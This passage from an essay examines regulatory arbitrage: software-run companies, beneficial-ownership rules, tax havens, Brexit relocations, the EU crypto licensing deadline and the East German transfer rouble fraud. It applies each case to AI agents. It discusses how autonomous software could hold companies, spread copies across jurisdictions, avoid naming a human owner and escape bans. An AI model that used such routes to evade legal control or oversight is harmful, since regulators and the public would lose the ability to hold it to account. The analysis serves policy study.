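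The right belongs to companies from the European Economic Area and from countries with a suitable treaty. When Britain left the EU, companies in Centros's position therefore lost the protection of the ruling, unless a treaty covers them. A company that chooses its law by registration is also exposed to changes in relations between two states that it cannot control.

A firmer limit, according to LoPucki, is that a government can seize a company's assets and operations as long as they remain in its country. The company therefore stays subject to that country's rules in practice, wherever it is registered. The government can also make compliance a condition of doing business there. A company with a warehouse in Texas gains little protection against Texas by registering in the Cayman Islands.

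LoPucki adds that governments have rarely used these powers to regulate the internal structure of foreign companies, and usually defer to the place of registration. They could stop deferring. Seizure would be least effective against a company that held cryptocurrency and rented its computers by the hour, because it would leave little behind to seize.

Software could also spread its risk before a law changed. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities. An entity with a copy in all ten would keep one on average, but it could still lose them all. If the governments decide independently, the chance that all ten adopt the ban is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). If they all make the same decision, it is 90%. Governments do copy each other, particularly after a scandal, so the true figure would probably lie in between. The hedge would still be attractive, because LoPucki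 found that registering a company could cost as little as $70.

### Detection: who has to name a human

To enforce a ban on algorithmic entities, the authorities would also have to identify them. Company registers are a poor guide, because the listed owner is often another company, registered in a country that may not record owners. A field experiment with shell companies also found that the agents who form companies for clients do not reliably check who those clients are.

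As a remedy, LoPucki discusses requiring every company to report its beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control it. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, recommends that governments be able to obtain this information, and it defines a beneficial owner as a natural person. A company with no human controller would have to report that it had none or commit fraud by naming someone.

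In 2018 LoPucki thought American legislation of this kind was unlikely to pass, and cited an estimate that an earlier bill had a 1% chance. But Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021, overriding President Trump's veto. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) recounts what followed. Reporting to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, began on 1 January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies. Court orders interrupted it in late 2024 and early 2025. On 2 March 2025, with Trump back in office, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce penalties against American citizens or domestic companies.

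That month, FinCEN's interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), exempted domestic companies altogether. On 11 August 2026, FinCEN announced that it was making the exemption permanent and would delete the information Americans had already submitted. The final rule took effect when it was published on 14 August (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*).

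Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report their owners, and only those who are not American. A foreign company whose owners are all American files a report that lists no owners. Such a report therefore gives an official no particular reason to suspect that the company has no human owner.

Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn both rules. They argue that FinCEN rewrote the Act by exempting nearly every company Congress meant it to cover, and they also want to stop the deletion. A federal appeals court had upheld the Act itself in December 2025, and Morrison Foerster reports that a petition to the Supreme Court was still pending in August.

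Congress never repealed the Act, but since the change of government most of the companies it was meant to cover no longer have any obligations under it. Companies that put off filing during the litigation no longer have to file, so they benefited from waiting, much as the planner does in the economic model of an uncertain law. The deletion may also be harder to reverse than the exemption, because if the states win after the records are gone, FinCEN would probably have to collect them again from companies that may since have dissolved or changed hands.

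A separate rule still requires banks to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. In February 2026 FinCEN relaxed the rule, so a bank may now limit these checks to when a customer opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on what it was told, and when its own risk procedures call for another check. If software gained control of a company that already had an account, the bank might not check the company's ownership again for years.

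### Would courts, banks and suppliers go along?

Scherer objects more broadly that a company run by software is absurd, and that judges would find some way to reject it whatever the statutes say. Bayern replies by asking how the case would reach a judge. Suppose a company controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn about the robot and sue. Bayern doubts that they have suffered any legal wrong. It would also be odd to let the seller have both the house and the money. By then the company may have made thousands of other transactions with people who did nothing wrong.

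Bayern adds that any line a court drew would be hard to defend. A company with one human member is plainly legal, even if that member has promised by contract never to interfere. One-person companies are now common, but they were once controversial too, because they arose from what people considered a loophole.

The reply works well against neighbours and disappointed sellers. It is weaker against a state that asks a court to dissolve the company, which Bayern accepts a state might do. The state wouldn't need to show that it had suffered a private wrong. Bayern explains in his essay that dissolution only begins a period of winding up, in which a company can sell what it owns and settle its affairs, so a judge could dissolve the company without undoing the sale of the house or any other past transaction.

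Banks and business partners may be more of an obstacle than judges, because they can decline to deal with a company they don't understand. Bayern answers that they often won't know that software controls the company, since LLC law doesn't require a company to show its operating agreement to someone selling it a house. LoPucki agrees that a company controlled by software could hire people to meet customers, appear in court and open bank accounts. Both also describe small online businesses that take payment in cryptocurrency and might never need a bank.

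For anything larger, I think the objection still has force. A bank that follows the rules will ask for the name of a human owner or controller, and the person who opens the account can't truthfully give one. Bayern observes that a single cooperative human could get round most of these difficulties. That is probably true, but somebody would then know about the arrangement and could be bribed, arrested or persuaded to talk.

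Finally, software needs computers to run on and money to pay for them. Under Bayern's scheme the company can own the hardware and buy everything else it needs out of its earnings. A simple program could run a business that resells cloud storage, but a complex business would need more intelligent software. In 2018 LoPucki suggested that IBM's Watson might be capable of running one, put the cost of a computer for a modified copy at $500,000 to $1 million, and expected such costs to fall. A business can now rent a much more capable model for a small fraction of that. But a company that rents its model depends on a supplier who can cut it off, and the right to sue for breach of contract is of little use once the software has stopped running.

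Bayern concedes that, to be fully autonomous, the software would have to detect lawsuits against the company and be able to hire a lawyer, unless its founder had put one on retainer. Otherwise anyone could sue, win by default because nobody answered, and collect from the company's assets.

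## Statistics on tax havens, banks and shell companies

Economists have measured for decades how companies, banks and wealthy households respond when rules differ between jurisdictions, but nobody has comparable figures for AI agents. Some of the measured conduct is regulatory arbitrage, and some, such as hiding a bank account from the tax office, is illegal. The illegal conduct still shows what people move, how soon they move it, and what happens when only some governments close a gap.

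### Profits that move without workers

A multinational company shifts profits when it reports them in a low-tax country while the work happens elsewhere. For example, its German subsidiary can pay its Irish subsidiary to use a patent. The fee lowers taxable profit in Germany and raises it in Ireland.

Economists can't observe whether a company made a payment to avoid tax, so they have to infer how much profit is shifted this way. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) uses official statistics on wages and profits to compare foreign-owned firms with local firms in the same country. In 2015, foreign-owned firms in Ireland reported $8 of pre-tax profit for every $1 they paid in wages, while local Irish firms reported about 50 cents. In high-tax countries, foreign-owned firms were slightly less profitable than local ones, so foreign ownership alone doesn't explain the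 Irish figure.

The method assumes that without profit shifting, foreign-owned firms in a tax haven would earn as much profit per dollar of wages as local firms do. If local firms in Ireland earn 50 cents per dollar of wages, and a foreign subsidiary there pays $10 million in wages and reports $80 million in profit, then $5 million counts as normal and $75 million as shifted. The estimate for all havens is $616 billion in 2015, or 36% of the profits that multinationals made outside their home countries. American companies shifted more than half of their foreign profits, and other companies about a quarter.

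The assumption is the weak point, because foreign firms might be more profitable for ordinary reasons, such as having more machinery or doing more research. Tørsløv and colleagues calculate that differences in capital can explain at most a tenth of the gap. They also made a second estimate of $649 billion from different data, the unusually large royalties, fees and interest that havens receive from abroad. Many earlier studies used company accounts, but the main commercial database of accounts contained only 17% of multinationals' global profits in 2012.

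The newest update, *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* (Gidron, Wier and Zucman), estimates that companies shifted $1,038 billion in 2023, or 34% of foreign profits. The share has fallen slightly since 2015, although the amount has grown by 69%.

All of the decline since 2018 comes from American companies, whose share fell from more than 50% to 41%. For companies based elsewhere, it rose from 27% to 31%. In December 2017 the United States cut its federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which reduced what a company could gain by moving profits out. The same statute introduced a minimum tax on some foreign income, so it is unclear from the figures which measure mattered more. Most other high-tax countries began a joint programme against profit shifting in 2016. The rise among non-American companies suggests that this programme achieved less than the American measures, though those companies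 might have shifted more without it. The data end before the global minimum tax came into force in 2024.

Critics dispute both the size of the estimates and what to call the practice. Scott Hodge of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objects to the label "tax evasion" in *The “Missing Profits of Nations” Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion*. Hodge has a point about the law, since much profit shifting is legal. But the estimate measures how far reported profits have become separated from wages, whatever the cause is called.

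*The State of Tax Justice 2025* (2025), by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, estimates that countries lost $1.7 trillion in tax to multinationals over six years, or about $280 billion a year. The $1,038 billion figure counts profits rather than tax. At a tax rate of 25%, for example, those profits would yield a similar amount, about $260 billion. The two sources differ more on the trend. Tax Justice Network reports a "dramatic escalation" in tax abuse by American companies after the 2017 statute, while Gidron and colleagues find that those companies sent a smaller share of their foreign profits to havens. They could both be right if the amount grew while the share fell.

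The reports that multinationals file on their profits in each country can also count the same profit twice when one subsidiary pays a dividend to another. Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) corrects for this in the years 2016 to 2019, after which new guidance told companies to leave such dividends out. The statistics behind the 36% estimate don't have this flaw. In *OECD Data Depicts Profit-Shifting Fight*, Harshberger (2025) interprets official data as showing a modest decline in profit shifting over the years, but still unusually high profits per employee in investment hubs.

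### What happened when havens signed treaties one by one

Bank deposits are even easier to move than profits. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. By the end of the year the havens had signed more than 300. But they signed almost a third of that year's treaties with each other, which helped them meet the G20's demand but did nothing for the countries whose residents were hiding money.

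In August 2009, France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information. Over the following months, somebody secretly recorded one of France's richest people discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with a wealth manager. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had promised France any information.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, tested whether other depositors did the same. They used confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which collects statistics from central banks. The data covered how much the residents of each country held in each of 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. This let them compare, for example, French deposits in Switzerland before and after the treaty with deposits that no treaty affected.

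A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. Some of those deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman think likely, they withdrew about 22% of their money. Most of the hidden money therefore stayed where it was. The treaties let a government request information only about a named person it already suspected, so many depositors may have thought they were still unlikely to be caught.

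The money that left seems to have gone mainly to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that had one. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and lost 15% of its deposits between 2007 and 2011, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

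The evidence for relocation is weaker than the evidence that covered deposits fell. When Johannesen and Zucman controlled for any other yearly changes in each country and each haven, they still found the fall but could no longer detect the relocation. The data also omit shares and bonds, and they list money held through a Panamanian shell company under Panama, whoever owns it. For this reason, almost a quarter of the deposits in havens appear to belong to other havens.

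In the study, deposits had fallen measurably by the second quarter after a treaty was signed, but treaties typically took three to five quarters to enter into force, so some depositors left during the transition. Some havens made the same exchange of information possible by changing their domestic law, without a new treaty. Those changes had no detectable effect on deposits, perhaps because fewer depositors heard about them. An AI agent that monitored every haven's legislation would be less likely to miss them.

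### When many countries act together

Governments made few requests for tax information under exchange on request. The United States made only 894 between 2006 and 2010 under its more than 80 tax treaties, although one Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

In 2014 governments agreed on the Common Reporting Standard. Banks in participating countries identify foreign account holders and report their balances and income every year, and governments pass the data on automatically. More than a hundred countries have joined, including most of the well-known havens, but the United States hasn't.

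*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) uses BIS data from the end of 2014 to September 2017. When a haven passed its law implementing the standard, deposits there fell by 11.9% relative to deposits in non-haven countries. Once the standard took effect, deposits in the United States were 10.9% higher than in comparable countries. Deposits fell by $46 billion in the havens and rose by $60 billion in the United States. The data don't track individual accounts, so they can't show for certain that the same money moved, and they cover too short a period to show whether the effect lasted.

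*Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019), which covers 1995 to 2018, finds that automatic exchange of tax information reduced foreign-owned deposits in offshore centres by 25% on average, much more than exchange on request did.

Falling deposits are an imperfect measure of success, because people can also comply by declaring an account and leaving the money in it. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review of the standard's first decade, reports that total offshore wealth has not fallen. But research using Danish tax records suggests that automatic exchange closed about 70% of the gap between the offshore tax Danish residents owed and what they paid. Other countries may have gained less, because their tax offices receive poorer data or lack the staff to use it.

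Money also moved into assets that the standard did not cover. Banks had to report accounts, but the standard did not require anyone to report property, and some owners bought property before it took effect. Parrinello cites research finding that about 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, or some $45 billion, went into British real estate. The standard did not cover crypto-assets either. Dozens of countries have committed to extending the exchange to crypto-assets, and fewer to extending it to property, with the first exchanges due in 2028. Owners will therefore have had well over a decade from the announcement of the original standard until these two gaps close.

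Enforcement matters as much as coverage. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2024) combined a new database on how countries enforce the standard with detailed records of bank transfers to Norway. According to Parrinello, strong enforcement in a haven increased the return of money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect.

*When Bankers Become Informants* (2025) studies enforcement using leaked data on more than 37,000 accounts at an offshore bank in the Isle of Man. According to Parrinello, the bank itself did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there. That duty fell on investment funds, trust companies and similar firms, some of which the account holders controlled. One bank can't represent all offshore banking, but this case shows how a reporting rule can cover an account whose owner controls the firm that has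 to report it.

### Banks and lighter regulation

Tax evaders have reason to prefer secrecy, but banks also need borrowers who repay and courts that enforce contracts.

*Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) combined international surveys of banking rules with BIS data on lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. Money tended to flow from countries with strict rules to countries with lighter ones. Other things being equal, foreign banks' claims grew about 2.6 percentage points a year faster in the country with the fewest restrictions on what banks may do than in the country with the most. This difference is substantial compared with the average growth rate of 2.9%.

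The same study also contains some of the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Growth was about 6 percentage points higher in a country whose creditor protection was one standard deviation stronger, more than twice the effect of going from the strictest restrictions to the lightest. Light regulation also attracted much more money to countries with advanced economies and secure property rights than to others, so a poor country with weak courts can't expect to become a banking centre just by repealing its rules.

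Houston and colleagues acknowledge that causation could run the other way, with governments changing their rules in response to flows of money, but the pattern held in several statistical checks. Their data are less useful for judging how fast banks react. Only three surveys cover the 12 years, and the study uses a survey of the rules at the end of 2002 for every year from 2000 to 2003, so it can't distinguish a bank that moved money within weeks of a new law from one that took two years.

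Banks can also respond to strict rules by taking more risk abroad. In *When the cat's away the mice will play* (2013), Ongena, Popov and Udell studied 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where western banks own much of the banking sector. Banks tended to have lower lending standards abroad when their home countries restricted their activities more tightly. Higher capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect.

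Strict rules that protected banks from competition at home, however, were associated with more careful lending abroad. One possible explanation is that banks take more risk abroad when regulation or competition puts pressure on their profits at home. If so, a regulator would need to ask how each rule affects profits, because asking whether a country is "strict" is too crude.

The main weakness of *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, a 2011 draft by Ongena, Popov and Udell, is that the researchers could not see which bank had approved or refused a loan. Instead, they recorded which banks had branches in each town and assumed that firms borrowed locally, more often from banks with more branches. In the Czech Republic, for instance, they could compare towns where an Austrian-owned bank dominated with towns where a Belgian-owned one did. A firm without audited accounts, which is a riskier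 borrower, was 6.9% less likely to be refused where the local banks faced tight restrictions in their home countries than where they faced light ones.

Most of these foreign banks operated through subsidiaries, which the host country also supervised. Stricter home-country rules therefore seem to have moved some risk into another regulator's jurisdiction without the bank relocating.

### Asking for a company without showing a passport

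All of this depends partly on whether a person can act through a company anonymously. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this and described the results in their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*. They posed as consultants who wanted a confidential company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. International standards require such firms to identify their customers.

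Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Surprisingly, providers in the classic tax havens followed the rules more often than providers in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, and so did providers in developing countries. One plausible reason is that rich countries had spent years pressing the havens to check their customers but had put less pressure on their own company-formation industry.

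Providers were no more likely to follow the international rules when the email mentioned them, even if it also mentioned penalties. They were less likely to ask for certified documents when offered extra money for confidentiality.

The researchers never bought the companies, so some providers might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. Many providers didn't reply, which could mean they were suspicious or just busy. The experiment is also more than a decade old, and rules on ownership have changed repeatedly since. It is still unusually relevant to AI agents because the providers saw only email text, which a language model can now write. A provider that doesn't check a customer's identity will not notice if the customer is an AI agent.

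Shell companies matter more in offshore finance than you would expect from their number. In the data Parrinello reviews from 16 countries, companies and other legal entities held only 3% of the accounts reported under the Common Reporting Standard, but 48% of the money. Tax authorities could match 82% to 96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer, but in Denmark and Britain they could identify the true owners of only 60% of the entities that should have disclosed them.

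### Firms that stay for the market

About two-thirds of multinationals' foreign profits stay out of havens by the estimates above, and many companies follow a strict rule even where it doesn't apply. Statistics on movement can therefore overstate how often strict rules drive business away.

In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford used the term "Brussels effect" to describe how EU rules can shape products in countries that never adopted them. A company must meet EU rules to sell in the EU. If making two versions of its product costs more than applying the EU rule everywhere, it may sell the EU version worldwide. Bradford's examples include European limits on chemicals and rules on data privacy.

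Bradford sets out five conditions for the effect. The jurisdiction needs a large market, officials who can enforce its rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The rules must target something that can't easily leave, such as consumers. And the company must find it impractical or too expensive to separate its conduct in that market from its conduct elsewhere. Bradford's evidence is mainly case studies, so it doesn't measure how often companies stay and comply, unlike the deposit data, which measure how often money leaves.

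The last two conditions explain much of the difference between the statistics on havens and Bradford's cases. A depositor in Paris can move money to Singapore and still live in Paris, but a carmaker can't move its European customers to another continent. The effect can fail even for a company that stays, as it did when Facebook changed its terms in 2018, because Facebook could separate its European users from the rest by contract at little cost.

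### From human movers to AI agents

In each of these cases, people moved the part of an activity that was not physical. Companies moved profits to Ireland without a matching workforce, and depositors moved money out of Guernsey while staying at home themselves. An AI agent's software, its accounts and the registration of any company it uses can be moved in the same way. The computers it runs on are harder to move, and its customers may not move at all. We should therefore expect an agent's registration or contracts to change well before the place where it does business, and a regulator that watches only for departing businesses could miss that earlier change.

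The record of partial tax agreements suggests that an agreement on AI rules could be useful even if some countries don't join. Treaties signed one by one seem mostly to have moved deposits around. The Common Reporting Standard has worked better, even without the world's largest financial centre, because it covered most of the alternatives at once and had countries share information automatically. The money that escaped it went to a country or assets it didn't cover, or through institutions that enforced it badly. Any agreement on AI agents would have to address the same three gaps.

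These data cover only moves by people and by organisations that people ran, so the figures apply most directly to a firm that uses AI to find gaps in the law. For an agent that works for an owner, they may understate how much would move, since some depositors probably stayed because they hadn't heard about the change or found moving too much trouble. They would overstate it if developers trained agents to refuse illegal acts, because much of the hidden money was held illegally. For an agent pursuing a goal no person gave it, the figures are a poor guide and could be too high or too low.

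People who move money also leave witnesses. The French recordings became public, newspapers reported them widely, and the $160 million eventually returned to France. The Isle of Man accounts reached researchers through a leak. An AI agent that did this work without a wealth manager or bank clerk might keep more complete records than they would, but fewer people would be able to hand those records over.

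## What people did before and during changes of law and government

The statistics on tax havens mostly measure behaviour over quarters and years, under rules that changed slowly. Case histories show the weeks and months around a single change more closely. People knew the dates of some of the changes below in advance. Other changes came when a state ended, and few people could say which rules would apply a year later.

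### Taking income before a tax rise

Bill Clinton won the US presidency in November 1992 after promising to raise taxes on high earners. Congress passed the increase in August 1993 but applied it from 1 January of that year, raising the top federal income tax rate from 31% to 39.6%. An executive who wanted income taxed at the old rate therefore had to take it in the roughly eight weeks between the election and the end of 1992, months before the law passed.

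Austan Goolsbee's *What Happens When You Tax the Rich* (2000) used detailed pay data on several thousand corporate executives from 1991 to 1995. Their taxable income fell significantly after the tax rise. This small group accounted for as much as 20% of the change in wage and salary income among the million richest taxpayers, and one executive accounted for more than 2%.

Almost all of the fall came from a change in timing. Many executives held stock options, which are rights to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. The gain counts as income in the year the executive uses the option, so the executive can choose the tax year. The press reported that Michael Eisner, who ran Disney, was among those who took their gains in 1992. Salaries and bonuses, which are harder to move to another year, barely responded.

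Goolsbee expresses the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in taxable income divided by the percentage change in what a taxpayer keeps of each extra dollar. At a 31% rate the taxpayer keeps 69 cents, and at 39.6% about 60 cents, or 12% less. The short-run elasticity was above one, so taxable income fell by more than 12%. A year later the elasticity was at most 0.4 and probably closer to zero, which implies a lasting fall of no more than 5%.

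Early figures on a new rule can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose an executive normally earns $1 million a year and moves $200,000 of it from 1993 to 1992. The executive's income then appears to drop by a third, from $1.2 million in 1992 to $800,000 in 1993, although the two-year total is unchanged.

Advance notice doesn't always produce this response. In *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman replicated the 1993 result with their own data but found no such shifting around other tax reforms. One reason may be that people need something whose timing they can easily change. Goolsbee's *Taxes, High-Income Executives, and the Perils of Revenue Estimation* found that stock options seem to make executives much more sensitive to the short-run timing of tax changes. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be anything whose legal effect depends on a date the agent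 can choose, such as registering something or signing a contract.

### Brexit: regulators who expected arbitrage

A financial firm licensed in one EU country can generally serve customers throughout the EU, an arrangement known as passporting. After Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, firms in London expected to lose this right and began seeking a licence in one of the other 27 countries. The cheapest solution would have been a letterbox entity, a company with an address and a licence in, say, Luxembourg, but with its staff and decision-making still in London. National regulators had some reason to allow this, because a firm they turned away might take its jobs and fees to a neighbouring country.

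In May 2017, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial market regulators, published an opinion on how to supervise firms relocating from the United Kingdom. British firms did not lose their access to the EU market until more than three and a half years later. ESMA wanted to limit "supervisory arbitrage" from the outset and keep regulators from competing too hard for relocating firms, according to Debevoise's *ESMA Publishes Opinion on Supervisory Approach to Relocations from the United Kingdom* (2017).

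*ESMA issues opinion on post-Brexit supervisory convergence* (2017), from the hedge fund trade body AIMA, lists the principles in ESMA's opinion. Regulators should not automatically recognise a firm's existing licence, and they should be able to verify the firm's objective reasons for relocating. They should also pay special attention to letterbox entities and allow firms to delegate work outside the EU only under strict conditions.

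The check on reasons works like an anti-avoidance rule, which disregards an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape another rule. A firm that planned to do most of its business in France but applied in a country with gentler supervision would have to explain why. The opinion also set substance requirements, which oblige a firm to have real staff and assets and make decisions where it registers. For example, key executives had to work there, and a firm could not send so many functions back to London that nobody was left to supervise them.

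Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA issues sector-specific principles on relocations from the UK to the EU27* (2017) reports that ESMA added three more detailed opinions in July 2017, on investment firms, investment management and secondary markets. In the opinion on investment management, ESMA told regulators to look harder at any fund manager with fewer than three full-time staff in the country to manage investments and risk or to oversee the firms it had delegated that work to. This gave regulators a number they could check, but three employees can't do much to control a large business run from elsewhere.

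Some of these demands went further than the legislation, according to Mondaq's *ESMA's opinions to support European supervisory convergence in the Brexit context*. That allowed ESMA to act without waiting for a new statute. But its opinions did not bind national regulators, and a firm could argue that it only had to meet the requirements in the law.

In 2021 the London think tank New Financial counted more than 440 financial firms that had moved staff or business to the EU or set up a new entity there. A year later the European Central Bank reviewed 264 trading desks that international banks had set up in the euro area. It found that about 70% passed their market risk to another part of the group, usually outside the EU, and it singled out 56 for supervisory action. ESMA's December 2022 review also criticised how some national regulators had handled relocations.

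No one can say how many more letterbox firms there would have been without the opinions, because no comparable group of countries went without them. The opinions seem to have made it harder to set up firms with the least real activity. But banks could still put people in Frankfurt or Paris and keep much of the risk in London, and supervisors spent years arguing with them about it.

### The crypto deadline of July 2026

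The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires firms that hold or trade crypto-assets for customers to get a licence, which is valid throughout the EU. According to Digital Watch's *Unlicensed crypto exchanges to be barred from EU under MiCA rules*, providers already operating legally before 30 December 2024 could continue without a MiCA licence until 1 July 2026, or until a regulator decided on their application if that was sooner. This temporary grandfathering gave firms a reason to start operating under national law before 30 December 2024, so that they would qualify for up to 18 months without the new licence.

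Member states could shorten the period, and many did. Germany ended it on 31 December 2025, according to PayTechLaw's *They are not kidding*. In the first half of 2026, a firm could therefore be operating illegally in Germany while a similar firm operated legally in a neighbouring country. ESMA's *Statement on the end of transitional periods under MiCA* (2026) notes that firms could not rely on the period if it had already ended in their country or if they had not operated legally before the starting date.

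Few firms had a licence when the last period ran out. *ESMA Serves Time on Unauthorised Crypto Providers* (Lambert, 2026) cites figures from the data firm Kaiko showing that only about 210 of more than 1,200 registered entities had obtained one by late June. Ten jurisdictions had issued none. A week before the deadline, ESMA (2026) told unlicensed firms, including some significant providers, to wind down in an orderly way and protect their clients. The figures don't show what happened to the other thousand or so entities. Some may have been dormant, and others may have applied late without trying to avoid the law.

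Much of the argument was about the licences that regulators granted. In July 2025 ESMA reviewed how Malta had authorised one crypto firm and concluded that the Maltese regulator should have examined the firm more thoroughly. That September the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly, and the head of the French regulator said it might refuse to honour licences from other member states. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving supervision of these firms to ESMA.

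MiCA had the same text in Malta and France, so this gap came from how strictly officials applied it. A firm or AI agent that compared only the member states' statutes would have missed it. To find it, they would need to know how regulators behave, which is harder to find out but can be partly inferred from the licences regulators issue.

### East Germany: turning soft roubles into hard marks

People had much less time to prepare in East Germany's last year. The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, the West German D-mark replaced the East German mark on 1 July 1990, and the country joined West Germany on 3 October. One of the costliest frauds of the period depended on the transfer rouble. The countries of Comecon, the Soviet-led trading bloc, had settled their trade in this unit of account since 1964.

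Nobody could spend a transfer rouble in a shop. When an East German exporter sold machines to Poland, East Germany's foreign trade bank, the Deutsche Außenhandelsbank, paid it 4.67 East German marks per transfer rouble. The bank received a credit in transfer roubles, which East Germany could use to pay for goods from the bloc. The system worked tolerably well as long as the state controlled everything that crossed the border and the exporter received a soft currency.

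Both conditions disappeared within a few months:

1. In early 1990 the East German government began to loosen the state's monopoly on foreign trade. People founded private trading firms, and the economics ministry granted some of them export permits.
2. On 18 May the two German states signed a treaty on monetary union. It kept the rouble settlement system going until the end of the year.
3. On 1 July the D-mark arrived. The bank now paid exporters 2.34 D-marks per transfer rouble, half the old figure, in a currency they could spend anywhere.
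4. Some firms bought western goods and exported them through the system as if they were East German. Others presented papers for deliveries that never took place.
5. The bank paid the firms in D-marks and kept the rouble credits. Some Comecon countries later refused to provide anything of value for credits that came from sham deals.

The German government told parliament in 1997 that it had left the gap open because Comecon countries had relied on existing contracts and East German jobs depended on those exports (Deutscher Bundestag, *Negative Auswirkungen auf Unternehmen durch Verfahren wegen Transferrubelverrechnungsverkehr*). The historian Rainer Karlsch writes in *Grauzonen und Wirtschaftskriminalität* that the government accepted the risk of abuse to give exporters time to adjust.

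### Where arbitrage ended and fraud began

Presenting papers for a delivery that never happened was fraud regardless of the change in currency. Prosecutors also brought charges over backdated contracts and false declarations of origin. Re-exporting western goods is a more interesting case because no East German rule expressly prohibited it.

The Deutscher Bundestag paper explains that nobody had needed to write a ban on re-exporting western goods, because East Germany controlled imports from the West so tightly that a private trader could not have obtained any. The government argued that the prohibition was inherent in the system. The members of parliament who had asked for the information belonged to the successor to East Germany's ruling party. They had already argued that there had been no such ban and that prosecutions had ruined legitimate firms.

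Under Yew and colleagues' test, a trader who openly exported western goods in June 1990 might have complied with the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. But the courts sided with the government, and the Federal Court of Justice held in 1995 and 1996 that firms had no right to the money if the transaction was not eligible for the settlement system. The government said that officials had issued nearly all East German export permits for western goods without knowing where the goods came from. It did not treat these permits as void, but after 3 October it gave them no weight when deciding whether to pay.

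This gap opened because one rule had an unstated dependence on another. Reformers who relaxed import controls and allowed private trade had no particular reason to think about rouble settlement, and the negotiators of the monetary union inherited the result. Searching the text of the settlement rules for contradictions would not have revealed the gap, because it came from the combined effect of three separate changes.

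### How much was lost and how much came back

ZERV, a police unit in Berlin that investigated these cases, estimated the damage at about DM 8 billion. According to Karlsch, the unit compared the DM 30 billion covered by export licences with the DM 38 billion that firms had converted or applied to convert, and counted the difference as loss. The finance ministry criticised this method and estimated the damage at between DM 1.4 billion and DM 2.5 billion.

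The ministry's figure is probably closer to the truth. The gap between licences and conversions is a crude measure of fraud. It could overstate fraud, because some of the gap could have innocent causes such as late paperwork, or understate it, because a licensed deal could still be fake. But the ministry was responsible for the budget that bore the loss, and it had supported the arrangement that made the fraud possible. The two bodies disagreed just as strongly about people who slipped illegally obtained East German cash into the currency conversion. ZERV estimated DM 6.8 billion, and the ministry estimated less than DM 1 billion.

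The courts dealt with smaller sums. By mid-1997, seven years after the event, the bank and its successors had sued for about DM 601 million, obtained enforceable judgments or a settlement for DM 528 million and collected DM 288 million, including interest. The amount collected was just under half of what they had sued for.

Twenty-four of the civil suits were partly about western goods. All 24 defendants were trading or service businesses founded in the first half of 1990, and together they had employed only 300 to 350 people. Nineteen had since ceased trading. The government suspected that some had done so to prevent enforcement of the judgments against them, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem in practice. These cases show that a new company with few staff could use the gap. The founding dates don't prove that anyone foresaw it, because East Germans had only just regained the freedom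 to start such firms.

The government tightened control over the conversion of transfer roubles before the system ended. From mid-October 1990, a federal group reviewed requests to convert them. The whole bloc stopped using them to settle trade on 1 January 1991 (Dabrowski, 2016).

### ZERV, a police force for one transition

East Germany's police and courts were being rebuilt while these deals took place, and Berlin had jurisdiction over far more cases than its police could handle. In 1993 all sixteen German states agreed to support a central unit in Berlin, ZERV, to investigate crimes by members of the former East German governments and crimes connected with unification. Innenministerium Nordrhein-Westfalen published the agreement in *Bekanntmachung des Abkommens über die Einrichtung einer Zentralen Polizeilichen Ermittlungsstelle* (1993).

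The other states lent Berlin detectives, normally for at least a year, and shared the cost. Their contributions went down if Berlin received confiscated assets as a result of ZERV's work. The agreement ran for ten years and required a review at the start of 1995, so the states treated the unit as temporary from the outset.

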